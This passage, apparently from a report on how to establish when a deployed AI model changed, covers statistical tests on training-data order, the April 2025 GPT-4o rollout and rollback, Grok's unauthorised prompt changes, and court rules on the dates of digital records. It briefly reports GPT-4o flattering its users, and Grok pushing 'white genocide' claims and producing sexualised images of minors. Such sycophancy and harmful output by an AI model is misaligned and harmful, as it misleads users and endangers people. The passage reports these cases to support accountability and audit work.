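If the developer shuffled the training data, an unrelated model should show this trend only by chance, so the test gives an exact *p*-value. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried it on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo. The *p*-value was at most one in 100 million in all but six cases. The trend is weak, with correlations typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so they used 100,000 tokens per test for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo.

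The test also revealed a probable error in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a popular research model. The model was supposedly trained on a dataset without duplicates, but the test strongly suggests (*p* = 10⁻⁶⁰) that its developers used the version with duplicates.

The test can show that a hosted model descends from certain weights and is therefore no older than they are. But the test requires the ordered training data, which most developers keep secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

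Researchers have also tested cases where only the suspect model's text survives. One method needed several hundred thousand tokens of that text. Another needed as few as 320, but it required retraining copies of the original model on the last 2% of its training data in a different order. Most of this work used tiny models, and the retraining would be very expensive for a leading one.

In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts, one after another, to see whether its internal activity revealed the order of the sets. A simple classifier that read this activity could distinguish facts in the first set from facts in the last about 90% of the time. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, accuracy fell to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on an old set again made it look like the newest,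 and sometimes reversed the apparent order of other sets. A developer could therefore scramble the evidence by accident, and the technique is a long way from use in court.

All these methods put versions in order or set an earliest date for the weights, but none shows that a version was deployed or that a prompt or filter changed.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users is unusually well documented, though much less of its timeline can be dated without OpenAI's help. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

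| Event | OpenAI's date | What outsiders could date |
|---|---|---|
| Trial with a small number of users | Before 24 April, no date given | Nothing |
| New version reaches all users | 24–25 April | Complaints by 25 April, and many examples by 27 April |
| New system prompt | Late on 27 April | Both prompts were public by 29 April |
| Return to the previous version | 28–29 April | No precise limit |

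The complaints would probably have led an expert to the wrong date. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive replied on 25 April to a user who found the model "very yes-man like lately". The rollout finished only that day, so "lately" may refer to something earlier. Two days later, according to VentureBeat (2025), Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". Know Your Meme's *GPT-4o Glazing Users*, a weak source, notes that some complaints came before the April update. Those users may have been in the trial, or they may have disliked the March version.

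The service also had more than two states. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) explains that OpenAI had released new weights as well as changing the prompt. Users therefore had the new weights with the corrected prompt for part of 28 April. The Decoder (2025) reports that the rollback to the old version finished overnight for free users and later on 29 April for paying users. Two people who compared answers that morning could have been using different weights under the name GPT-4o. Lambert wished that OpenAI would give the new version an official identifier.

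OpenAI's own records also need careful reading. The 2 May account first dates the rollout to 25 April and only later gives 24 April as the start. In the release notes, the 25 April entry lists better memory and "subtle changes" to the model's manner. The 29 April entry links to the 2 May account, so someone must have edited the entry on 2 May or later. The edit helped readers and shows no sign of bad faith, but an expert would be wrong to treat the whole entry as written on 29 April.

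### Grok's prompt and image restrictions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. Each answer has a date and time, so changes in Grok's behaviour should be easy to trace.

In February 2025, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025), an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.

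In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI dates an unauthorised prompt change to about 3:15 AM "PST" on 14 May. California was on daylight time, so PST is the wrong abbreviation. The time was 11:15 Universal Time if PST is taken literally, but 10:15 if the writer meant local time in California.

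The statement itself has two dates. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI posted it late on Thursday (15 May), while the copy in Engadget's article is dated 16 May. A difference in time zones would explain this.

Outsiders could in principle have narrowed the range by finding the last normal reply and the first odd one, provided the odd replies were frequent enough. But Platformer reports that Grok stopped giving odd replies within a few hours and that many of them were deleted. xAI, which develops Grok, had also owned X since March 2025, so it controlled the record of Grok's replies. Reporters' screenshots and archived pages are more independent of the company.

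After this incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. GitHub's records can show when xAI published a change, but not when the live chatbot began using it. An employee who can bypass approval may also be able to bypass publication. Published prompts also don't establish what caused a particular answer. When Grok questioned the Holocaust death toll that month, The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the 14 May change was responsible.

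The problem was worse with images. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could produce sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, American state attorneys general demanded action, and xAI restricted image generation in early 2026. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it is still unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed as a fix. A dated image shows that some version could make it on that day. A later refusal could come from new weights, a new filter, a different prompt or a limit on the user's account. To tell these causes apart, regulators need xAI's request logs and configuration records.

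### An invented case: 20 February or 3 March?

Suppose a developer's change log dates the entry "new weights live" to 20 February 2027. A customer in Lyon has been sending the service the same question every hour to check that it is working, and has kept the replies with their log probabilities. The reply at 14:00 Universal Time on 3 March comes from the old version, and the reply at 15:00 comes from the new one. An outside authority timestamped the new weights on 2 March.

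| Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Log entry with the date 20 February | Somebody connected the change with that date |
| Timestamp of 2 March | The new weights existed by then |
| Old version's reply at 14:00 on 3 March | The customer's endpoint had not yet switched for good |
| New version's reply at 15:00 on 3 March | It had switched by then |

To combine the evidence, the expert takes the latest of the earliest possible dates, *e*, and the earliest of the latest possible dates, *l*:

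start of range = max(*e*₁, *e*₂, …)

end of range = min(*l*₁, *l*₂, …)

The lasting switch on this endpoint therefore happened between 14:00 and 15:00 on 3 March. If the start of a range is later than its end, either some of the evidence is wrong or the evidence concerns different events.

The timestamp is consistent with a release on 20 February, because the developer may have finished the weights in January. A release on that date would be impossible if the new weights contained the result of a football match played on 27 February.

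The log entry may also have an innocent explanation:

- The training team finished the weights on 20 February, or a manager approved them.
- The developer planned the release for that day, and nobody corrected the entry after a delay.
- The new weights went to staff, another region or a small trial first.
- The developer released them, withdrew them because of a fault and released them again on 3 March.
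- The entry concerns another change, and its author described it badly.

The last of these is more likely than it may seem. Chauvin and colleagues detected nine changes at the provider Fireworks in 4.1 years of combined monitoring, or 2.2 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has about a 6% chance of an unrelated change in any 11 days. The actual chance may be higher, because their strict rule counted only large changes.

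The expert can test some of these explanations against the customer's older replies. If the hourly record goes back to January and every reply until 3 March came from the old version, the developer cannot have switched this endpoint to the new version on 20 February and left it that way for more than an hour. To find out when somebody wrote the log entry, the expert should check the log for signs of backdating.

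### A trial on 5% of traffic

The developer might reply that on 20 February it sent 5% of requests to the new weights. If it chose those requests at random, each of the customer's hourly probes had a 95% chance of missing the trial. The chance that *n* probes all missed it is

0.95ⁿ

For the 24 probes of a single day, this chance is 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29, so a day of old answers is weak evidence against a one-day trial. The customer would have needed 59 probes to reduce the chance to 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05.

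A longer trial is much harder to miss. If it ran from 14:00 on 20 February until the switch on 3 March, about 264 probes were sent during it, and the chance that none of them detected it is about one in 760,000.

This calculation assumes that each probe is routed independently. Many companies instead assign whole accounts to a trial, so that a user doesn't get a different model with every message. All the customer's probes then go to the same version, and the chance of missing the trial stays at 95% unless probes are also sent from other accounts. The calculation also assumes that every reply from the new version is recognisable. If the expert can recognise only half of them, the chance that 59 probes all miss the trial rises from 5% to about 22%.

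Nor does a 5% chance of missing a trial mean that there was a 95% chance of no trial. That depends on how likely a trial was to begin with. If the expert considered it as likely as not, 24 missed probes would reduce the probability of a one-day trial to

0.29 ÷ (0.29 + 1) ≈ 22%

If other records already made the trial very likely, the same probes would hardly change the conclusion. An expert should therefore report the chance that the probes would miss a trial, and leave how likely it is that one took place to whoever weighs all the evidence.

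### Wording the finding

"The model changed on 3 March" claims too much, because the customer's replies concern one endpoint. A more careful finding would be:

> This customer's endpoint switched from version A to version B between 14:00 and 15:00 Universal Time on 3 March 2027 and stayed on version B for the rest of the record. The weights of version B existed by 2 March. The log entry dated 20 February does not match this switch. The evidence does not establish when other customers received version B, or why the entry has that date.

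The "Version B" part of the finding needs its own evidence, because new hardware can also change the replies. Ideally, the expert loads the stamped weights and confirms that they reproduce the reply from 15:00. The finding should list its assumptions and the evidence that would overturn each one.

| Assumption | What would overturn it |
|---|---|
| The replies distinguish the two versions | The old weights give the 15:00 reply when they run on the developer's newer chips |
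| The customer's clock was right | The provider's request log has the same requests at other times |
| The service computed each reply afresh | The provider's records show that the 14:00 reply was a saved copy of an earlier one |
| The customer's record is complete and unedited | Backups or outside timestamps contain different replies |
| The stamped weights are the ones that went live | They do not reproduce the 15:00 reply under the same configuration |

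The third assumption can fail because some services save answers to repeated questions to reduce costs. If the 14:00 reply was a saved answer, the switch could have happened before 14:00, and the start of the range would move back to the last reply that the old version is known to have computed.

The expert should also not call the entry "backdated" without evidence of when somebody wrote it and what that person knew. The replies from 3 March show only that the date in the log is wrong for this endpoint.

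## What courts presume about the date of a digital record

An expert who has narrowed a change to one hour on 3 March still has to present that finding to a judge, who also has legal rules to apply. Some of these rules are **presumptions**, under which the court treats a fact as true until the other side produces enough evidence against it. Several presumptions concern the dates of records or the reliability of the computers that keep them, but most cover less than the party relying on them would like.

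### Deeds and wills

Courts had to date undated changes to documents long before there were computers. A deed (a formal signed document, such as one that transfers land) might have one word crossed out and another written above it, with nothing to show whether the change was made before or after signing. In *Doe d. Tatum v Catomore* (1851), the English Court of Queen's Bench presumed that it was made before. For wills, courts presumed the opposite. The Privy Council held in *Cooper v Bockett*, in the 1840s, that unwitnessed changes to a will were presumed to have been made after signing, and the New York Surrogate's Court traced the rule to that case in *Wetmore v. Carryl* (1882).

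In 1851 Lord Campbell, the chief justice, explained why courts presume that a change to a deed was made before signing but do not presume this for a will. Changing a deed after it is signed is a fraud or some other wrong, and courts do not presume wrongdoing. People may change their own wills whenever they like, so courts have no similar reason to assume that a change came early. A statute of 1837 also made changes to a will after signing ineffective unless the person signed them in front of witnesses, and presuming that changes were made earlier would have made that rule easy to avoid. In *Cooper v Bockett*, the Privy Council held that whoever puts forward a document that looks doubtful on its face must "clear up the doubts". Nobody did so in that case, and the will took effect in its original wording.

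Suppose a manager at an AI developer signed a release record on 2 April. In the line "medical filter: on", someone has struck out "on" and written "off" without dating the change. A court would presume that the change was made before the manager signed if it treated the record like a deed, and afterwards if it treated the record like a will.

The reasoning about wills fits most of these records better than the reasoning about deeds. Engineers are supposed to update a configuration file, so a later edit is no sign of fraud, and the deed rule loses its justification. A developer's safety report published under California's SB 53 is more like a deed, because readers rely on the published text and a silent change would mislead them. But both rules were made for visible changes, and an edited file normally shows no mark of the edit. The rules also place a change only before or after a signing,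 which most logs don't have. An anchor could take the place of the signing, but then comparing hashes would show whether the record had changed since the anchor, and no presumption would be needed.

American courts have disagreed about whether to presume that a change to a document was made before or after it was signed. According to *Of Alteration*, a chapter from an old legal treatise reproduced on Chest of Books, courts generally presume that an evident and unexplained alteration to any document came after the signing. In *Burgess Co. v. Blake*, reproduced on Midpage, an Alabama court accepted the opposite rule for deeds, presuming that a change came before the signing unless it looks suspicious. The change in that case added 40 acres to a sale of land, but another clause still gave the total as 200.32 acres when it should have been 240.32. The court concluded that the change came after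 the signing, since the parties would otherwise probably have noticed the wrong total. An auditor reasons in much the same way about a log entry that conflicts with the entries around it.

Who benefits from a change can also matter. In *John W. Pullen v John Shaw adm'r. of W. S. Roberts*, an early North Carolina case, an altered date on a bond cost the creditor a year's interest. The court presumed that the change was made before the bond was signed. A creditor would have little reason to forge a date that lost him money. By the same logic, an undated edit that makes a developer look late deserves less suspicion than one that makes it look on time.

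### Dates with statutory protection

Some newer laws contain presumptions about electronic records in particular. Each has its own exact scope.

| Rule | What the court presumes | What rebuts it |
|---|---|---|
| EU: eIDAS, Article 41(2) | The date and time in a qualified timestamp are accurate, and the stamped data has not changed | Proof to the contrary; the article lists no particular grounds |
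| EU: eIDAS, Article 45k(2) | The records in a qualified electronic ledger are in their true order and have not changed | Proof to the contrary; the article lists no particular grounds |
| Vermont: 12 V.S.A. § 1913 | A record verified with a blockchain is authentic, and the time of its entry and the person who entered it are as shown | Enough evidence to support a contrary finding |
| China: Online Litigation Rules, Article 16 | Data stored on a blockchain has not changed since its upload, if a technical check finds that it matches | Enough evidence to the contrary |

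*Regulation (EU) No 910/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as eIDAS, makes courts presume that the date on a qualified timestamp is accurate. A challenger could rebut the presumption by showing that the timestamp authority's clock was wrong or that somebody had stolen its signing key. The presumption does not cover a file whose hash differs from the one in the timestamp. Timestamps from unqualified services get no presumption, but Article 41(1) forbids courts to reject them merely because they are electronic or unqualified. A developer can therefore rely on an OpenTimestamps proof, but must persuade the court that the date is right. The UK kept both the presumption and the Article 41(1) rule when it left the EU.

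The EU added the rule on ledgers in 2024. According to the text on Better Regulation, a database of legislation, the presumption covers the records' "sequential chronological ordering" and integrity, but the text does not mention the clock time of an entry. The order can still help to date an entry. If entry 51 in a qualified ledger records a redesign, and entry 52 contains a qualified timestamp from 30 November 2027, a court should presume that entry 51 is at least as old as entry 52. Showing that entry 52 was added on the day of its timestamp, rather than later, would take a further step.

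Few existing logs would count as qualified electronic ledgers. *Article 45l Requirements for qualified electronic ledgers* (2024), on Better Regulation, requires one or more qualified trust service providers, which are companies under official supervision, to create and manage the ledger. Any later change to the data must be immediately detectable. Bitcoin has no such manager, and a developer's own log would not qualify however good its hash chain is. The European Commission's detailed rules set common specifications for recording data in these ledgers, and Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law, reproduces the reasons for them.

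Vermont Statutes Online's *Blockchain enabling* applies only to a "decentralized" ledger or database that works by consensus, so it also excludes a log on one developer's servers. The simplest way to get a record admitted as evidence is to attach a sworn declaration from a qualified person. The declaration must state when the record entered the blockchain and when it was retrieved, and confirm that keeping such records there was a regular practice. A service such as OpenTimestamps puts only a combined hash of many files into the blockchain, so a court might have to decide whether that counts as registering an individual file.

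Vermont's presumption also has a limited effect on the burden of proof, which can mean either the duty to produce some evidence on a point or the duty to persuade the court. The challenger has only the first duty. Under the statute, the presumption does not extend to the "truthfulness, validity, or legal status" of the record's contents.

China's Supreme People's Court issued its Online Litigation Rules in 2021. Article 16 allows, but does not require, a judge to find that stored data has not changed. If the other side objects with reasons, Article 17 directs the judge to consider, among other things, whether the party offering the data has ties to the company that runs the storage platform and used them to interfere. If the data was already false when somebody uploaded it, Article 18 has the judge look at where it came from and how it arose, and the judge can ask the party that offered it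 for an explanation. Of the four, the Chinese rules are the most explicit about data that was false when uploaded but has not changed since.

All four rules concern what happened to a record after a timestamp service or ledger processed it. Suppose the developer in the Lyon case had obtained a qualified timestamp on 20 February for the log entry "new weights live". A French court would presume that the entry existed that day in exactly those words. It could still find that the entry, perhaps through an honest mistake, was untrue for the customer in Lyon, who got the old version's answers until 3 March. The developer needs other evidence, such as routing records or signed attestations, to connect any stamped file or entry with the service customers used.

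### How judges have treated outside dates

In March 2025 a court in Marseille accepted blockchain timestamps in a copyright case between two fashion companies, AZ Factory and Valeria Moda. AZ Factory had timestamped its designs in May and September 2021. The court held that the two timestamp reports established the company's ownership of the economic rights in the clothes, an inference that went beyond the dates themselves. An AI developer could similarly use timestamps to argue that its weights existed by a certain date, but showing that users were getting those weights would require a different inference. The judgment comes from a court of first instance and does not bind other courts, even in France.

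Archived web pages are often easier to find than timestamps. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, has saved copies of web pages since 1996 and records when it captured each one. In patent disputes, a copy can show that an invention was public before the patent application. In T 1134/06 (2007), a Board of Appeal of the European Patent Office required very strict proof of the dates of such pages. In T 286/10 (2014), another board required only that the date be more likely right than wrong. It presumed the Internet Archive's dates were correct because it considered the archive trustworthy enough, so the patent owner had to produce evidence for doubting them.

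That approach would help date changes in a developer's public statements. If the Internet Archive captured OpenAI's release notes on the April 2025 rollback before and after an edit, the capture dates would show the earliest and latest times the edit could have been made. They would not confirm the rollout dates OpenAI gives on the page. An archived page can also contain images and other parts captured on different days, so an expert should check the capture time of the part that matters.

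American judges are often more cautious. In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), a federal appeals court held that a judge should not have accepted an archived page by **judicial notice**, which means accepting a fact without evidence because nobody could reasonably dispute it. Parties usually avoid the problem by getting a sworn statement from the Internet Archive about how it captures and dates pages.

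### Getting a log into evidence in the United States

A US federal judge first decides whether a record is admissible, meaning that the jury, or the judge in a trial without one, may consider it. How much the record proves is a separate question. Four of the Federal Rules of Evidence are especially relevant to a developer's logs.

| Rule | What the party offering the record has to show | What remains open |
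|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(9) | The process or system that made the record produces accurate results | Whether it did so on the day in dispute |
| 902(13) | The same kind of foundation, in a qualified person's written certificate instead of live testimony | Whether the information is reliable |
| 902(14) | A copy matches the original, which a qualified person certifies, usually after comparing hashes | Whether somebody changed the original before the copying |
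| 803(6) | Someone with knowledge made the record at or near the time, as a regular business practice | Whether the entry is true |

The first three rules concern **authentication**, which is evidence that a record is what a party says it is. The standard is low, because the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the record authentic. A certificate under Rule 902(14) can be correct even if the original log contains a backdated entry.

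Rule 803(6) is an exception to the ban on hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true. If the developer offers an employee's entry "model updated, March" to prove when the update happened, the entry is hearsay. The exception could fail if the entry is dated 2 April but the entries around it in the database come from June, because it would then not have been made at or near the time of the update. The judge must find it more likely than not that the exception's conditions are met, but it is up to the opponent to show that the source or method is untrustworthy. An injured user can offer the same entry against the developer more easily, because a party's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent offers them. Lines that software writes automatically are usually not hearsay either, because no person made the statement.

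*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses the rule that lets a party authenticate a record by showing that the system that produced it gives accurate results. The essay surveys federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 and describes a criticism that the rule confuses authentication with reliability. It also reports an official memo's warning that repealing the rule could make simple machine records harder to authenticate.

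*In re Vinhnee* (2005) is the best-known case about what happens to a record between storage and trial. American Express asked a court to rule that bankruptcy should not wipe out a cardholder's debts. The company lost, even though the cardholder did not come to the trial, because it had not laid a proper foundation for its computer records. The judge let the company submit a further statement after the trial, but the statement mostly identified the equipment and software and asserted that they were reliable.

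A bankruptcy appeal panel upheld the decision and was less concerned with how American Express had created the records than with how it had preserved them. The panel wanted to know who could get into the database and the program, how the company logged changes, what backups it made and how it audited the system. An auditor would ask a developer the same things about a deployment log. Many American courts demand much less, however, and a certificate from a release engineer will often be enough.

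Even a strict judge who admits a log has not decided when the model changed. In the Lyon case, a judge could admit both the entry dated 20 February and the customer's replies from 3 March. The jury could believe the replies and disregard the entry, or conclude that the entry concerned a test in another region. A lawyer who fails to keep a doubtful log out can still use all the evidence of backdating to challenge its date at trial.

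### Proposed Rule 707

Neither a log nor its certificate can be cross-examined like a witness, and this is a greater problem when the evidence is a conclusion drawn by an AI system. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the federal committee on evidence, explains the concern behind a proposed Rule 707, which is that a party might avoid Rule 702's reliability standards for expert witnesses by offering an AI system's conclusion without an expert.

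Under the revised draft from May 2026, a party offering AI evidence would have to show that the evidence is helpful, is based on sufficient data and comes from reliable methods that were reliably applied. The party would ordinarily need an expert to show this and would have to notify the other side in advance. The draft explanatory note suggests that courts ask which records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce its output. The note also repeats an older warning that a certificate under Rule 902(13) does not prevent an objection "that the information produced is unreliable".

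An ordinary deployment log would probably not fall under Rule 707, because it records events and offers no expert opinion. The rule would apply more naturally if a party fed years of saved chats to an AI tool and offered the tool's estimate of when the model changed. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), speakers at the committee's meeting on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software".

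The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for evidence that someone may have fabricated with generative AI. The challenger would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The rule would cover a log that an employee forged with a chatbot's help, but not one forged by hand. The committee has little experience to draw on, since only 15 of 931 surveyed judges reported a deepfake challenge.

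Neither draft is in force, so for now lawyers in a dispute over a model's date have to work with the older rules. Public comment on Rule 707 closed in February 2026, and in June the committee above Furman's sent the rule back for more study (Proskauer, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported on 3 November that officials were moving towards shelving the project.

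### The English presumption that computers work

English criminal courts make a much more generous assumption about computers, although the law was once strict. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a statement in a computer-produced document was admissible only if the party offering it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

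The Law Commission, an official body that recommends legal reforms, proposed in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. Parliament repealed it in 1999. Since 2000, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly at the relevant time. If the other side shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it was.

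Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* argues that the Law Commission ignored expert advice when it recommended the repeal. It also reports the barrister Paul Marshall's view that the Commission wrongly believed operators can see most computer errors and cause most of them through typing mistakes.

The Post Office had supported the repeal and soon benefited from it. In 1999 it began introducing Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often accused the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. According to PLC Magazine's *Technology In Disputes* (2025), courts had convicted more than 900 subpostmasters by 2015, most of them in cases the Post Office itself prosecuted.

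The presumption could in theory be rebutted, but the Post Office and Fujitsu had the evidence needed to do so. Solicitors Journal explains that the Post Office knew about bugs that a subpostmaster could not see, but did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. Subpostmasters who blamed the computer had only their own branch's figures, which came from the same computer.

Hundreds of subpostmasters exposed Horizon's faults in a civil case, *Bates v Post Office*. On 16 December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original Horizon system was not remotely robust and that there was a material risk of its bugs causing false shortfalls. He compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat.

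He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. The Post Office had denied this for years. For part of the period, the logs of Fujitsu's most powerful user accounts recorded only when someone logged on and off, not what they did. A branch's records could therefore look complete and still contain transactions the branch had never made. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024.

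The judgment on remote access is most relevant to a disputed change log. An employee can enter a false date on a log server that works perfectly, so an expert can accept that the computer was operating correctly and still argue that the date is wrong. Section 69's first condition, on improper use, covered this possibility, but the presumption that replaced the section concerns only correct operation.

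Many disputes over a model's date will be civil cases. PLC Magazine points out that when Parliament repealed the old civil rule in 1995, no equivalent presumption replaced it. But under rule 32.19 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a party is treated as admitting that a document disclosed by the other side is authentic unless it serves a notice in time requiring proof. A claimant who suspects backdating but fails to serve this notice can lose the point, whether or not the developer's computers were working properly.

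### The 2025 review and its outcome

Between 21 January and 15 April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence about the presumption. It suggested that reform should cover evidence "generated by software", such as Horizon's accounts or the results of automated fraud detection. It wanted to leave out material that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

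That boundary is hard to apply to a developer's change log, because a single page might contain records on both sides of it. A line that the deployment software writes by itself presumably counts as generated by software. An entry that an employee types into a ticket looks more like a message, even though the ticket system adds the date.

The review has not produced a new law. On 11 February 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment by Baroness Chakrabarti that would have changed the presumption. Lord Arbuthnot asked about the Law Society's idea of a system of assurances, and the minister, Baroness Levitt, replied that the government was evaluating it (Parallel Parliament's page on Lord Arbuthnot's contributions). By 10 March, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), peers were discussing a solution through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how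 criminal cases are run. Arbuthnot said that this would leave the presumption in place, and asked whether the civil rules would change too. In September 2026, after the end of the Starmer government that had asked for the responses, the ministry was still promising on its page to publish a summary of them "in due course".

### Keeping or abandoning the presumption

The main argument for the presumption is practical. Nearly every prosecution now involves some digital evidence, and a fraud case can involve thousands of documents. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* warns that making prosecutors prove that every device works could delay cases. In *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, Thimbleby considers the presumption naive but accepts that it speeds up litigation. Without it, a defendant with no real doubt about a record could demand proof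 just to cause trouble.

The ministry also argues that the Post Office cases went wrong because people deliberately failed to examine and disclose evidence, and that a different presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. This argument is only partly convincing. If the Post Office had been required to show that Horizon worked, it might still have lied, but it could not have won without producing evidence on the point it was hiding.

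In the February debate, Arbuthnot argued that bugs are inevitable in any program, so the law presumes something everyone knows to be false. In March, Baroness Kidron asked how people can challenge a system's evidence without proper access to it. Her objection is the stronger one in a dispute with an AI developer, because a user injured by a chatbot's advice cannot inspect the log server, and the developer, who could most easily find a fault, benefits from the presumption.

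Removing the presumption might be less disruptive than its supporters fear. In *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025), CILEX, a professional body for lawyers in England and Wales, expects that courts would soon settle on what proof they needed and that practitioners would adjust. EMM Legal is more wary, and its *'Hard Cases Make Bad Laws'* says the review could lead to one of the biggest changes to prosecutors' duties in a generation. Fraser, the judge who exposed Horizon's faults, sees no simple replacement for the current rule, according to a Computer Weekly headline.

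A system of assurances is a sensible compromise, provided the assurances cover tampering as well as faults. For a change log, the developer could state who was able to edit old entries, whether the software recorded those edits, and whether anyone outside the company has an anchor. These are close to the questions in *Vinhnee*, and a developer with good controls could answer them in a page or two. A developer without them would have to admit that its administrators could have changed the date, and the court could weigh the log accordingly.

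## Who must prove an alteration, and what follows when logs are missing

A judge who distrusts a developer's log still has to decide the case. If the other evidence leaves the date of the alteration in doubt, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. That burden has two parts, the **burden of producing evidence** on a point and the **burden of persuasion**, which in most civil cases means showing the point is more likely true than not.

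Suppose the woman in Ohio claims that the developer had already switched off its medical filter when she got the advice on 20 March. She has to persuade the jury of that, and this duty stays with her throughout the trial. The duty to produce evidence moves back and forth:

1. She produces her saved chat, with an answer that the filter would normally have blocked. A jury could now find for her, so the developer has to respond.
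2. The developer produces a log in which the filter goes off on 24 March.
3. Her expert shows from the entry's number in the database that somebody wrote it in June. The developer now needs evidence that explains the entry.

If the developer has no explanation, the jury can disregard the log and rely on the chat. If the developer has a plausible explanation and the jury finds the two accounts equally likely, the plaintiff loses.

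An apparent alteration usually shifts only the duty to produce evidence. Most presumptions in US federal civil cases work the same way under Federal Rule of Evidence 301. Some state rules go further. California's courts presume that a printout accurately shows the data in a computer, but once the other side produces evidence that the printout is unreliable, the party relying on it must prove that it is accurate. This rule covers only whether the printout matches the stored data, so an accurate printout can still contain a backdated entry.

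### California's rule on altered writings

Section 1402 of California's Evidence Code deals with alterations directly. It applies when someone has altered a writing after its execution, or appears to have done so, in a part that matters to the dispute. The party that produces the writing as genuine must "account for the alteration". It can show any of the following:

- somebody else made the change without its agreement
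- the people affected by the change consented to it
- the change was otherwise proper or innocent
- the change did not affect the document's meaning or language.

A party that cannot do this may not use the writing as evidence.

California's definition of a writing includes electronic records, so it covers deployment logs. But "execution" normally means signing, so the section fits logs awkwardly, as do the old presumptions about deeds and wills. A court could treat saving an entry as its execution, or decide that the section was meant for contracts and deeds rather than logs.

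Backdating raises another problem. If an employee wrote an entry in June and dated it 2 April, the entry has not changed since it was written, so the developer could argue that there is no alteration to account for. The other side would reply that the relevant writing is the whole log, and that adding an entry to its April portion in June altered it. That seems the better reading, since otherwise a forger could avoid the section by adding false entries instead of editing real ones.

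The section also applies only after the opponent finds a sign of the change, such as a number out of sequence. If the employee then testifies that she entered the April date from her notes while catching up on paperwork, the judge may accept that as innocent and admit the log, though the jury can still disbelieve the date.

Section 1402 requires only the party offering the log as genuine to explain it, so an injured user who offers it to expose the false entry does not have to. If she attacks one entry but relies on another, the developer might argue that she must explain the log too. Federal courts use their own rules of evidence, so section 1402 matters mainly in California's state courts.

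### Medical records and their audit trails

Courts have much more experience with doubtful hospital records than with doubtful model logs. U.S. federal health-privacy rules require hospitals to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. The resulting **audit trail** shows who opened or changed a patient's record and when.

In *Gilbert v. Highland Hospital* (2016), a New York trial court ordered a hospital to hand over the audit trail, which could help show whether a senior doctor had been involved in a patient's emergency care. An appeal court ordered similar disclosure in *Vargas v. Lee* (2019) for the period after a patient's operation. Neither patient first had to prove that somebody had falsified the record, which is sensible because the audit trail is often the only way to find out. The nearest equivalent for a developer's change log is the access log of the system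 that stores it, and a user's lawyers should request both together.

If the original record survives, a court can let the jury compare the versions. In *Rosenblit v. Zimmerman* (2001), a chiropractor altered a patient's paper records, but the patient had obtained the originals before trial. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the jury should have heard about the alteration. It rejected her separate concealment claim because she had the evidence she needed.

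A missing record can even shift the burden of persuasion, along with the duty to produce evidence. In *Public Health Trust of Dade County v. Valcin* (1987), a woman had a ruptured ectopic pregnancy after a sterilisation operation, and the hospital could not produce the surgeon's report. Florida's Supreme Court held that if the missing report hindered her from proving negligence, the hospital had to prove that the operation was not negligent. Alaska's Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Sweet v. Sisters of Providence* (1995), where records of a newborn's care had gone missing.

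These two decisions are only a partial guide to a case about a missing deployment log, because hospitals have a clear duty to write and keep a report of each operation. Few AI developers yet have a comparable duty to record which version answered each user, so a court has less reason to treat a missing record as the developer's fault.

### Rule 37(e), step by step

American federal courts deal with lost electronic records under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which took its present form in 2015. The judge works through these steps:

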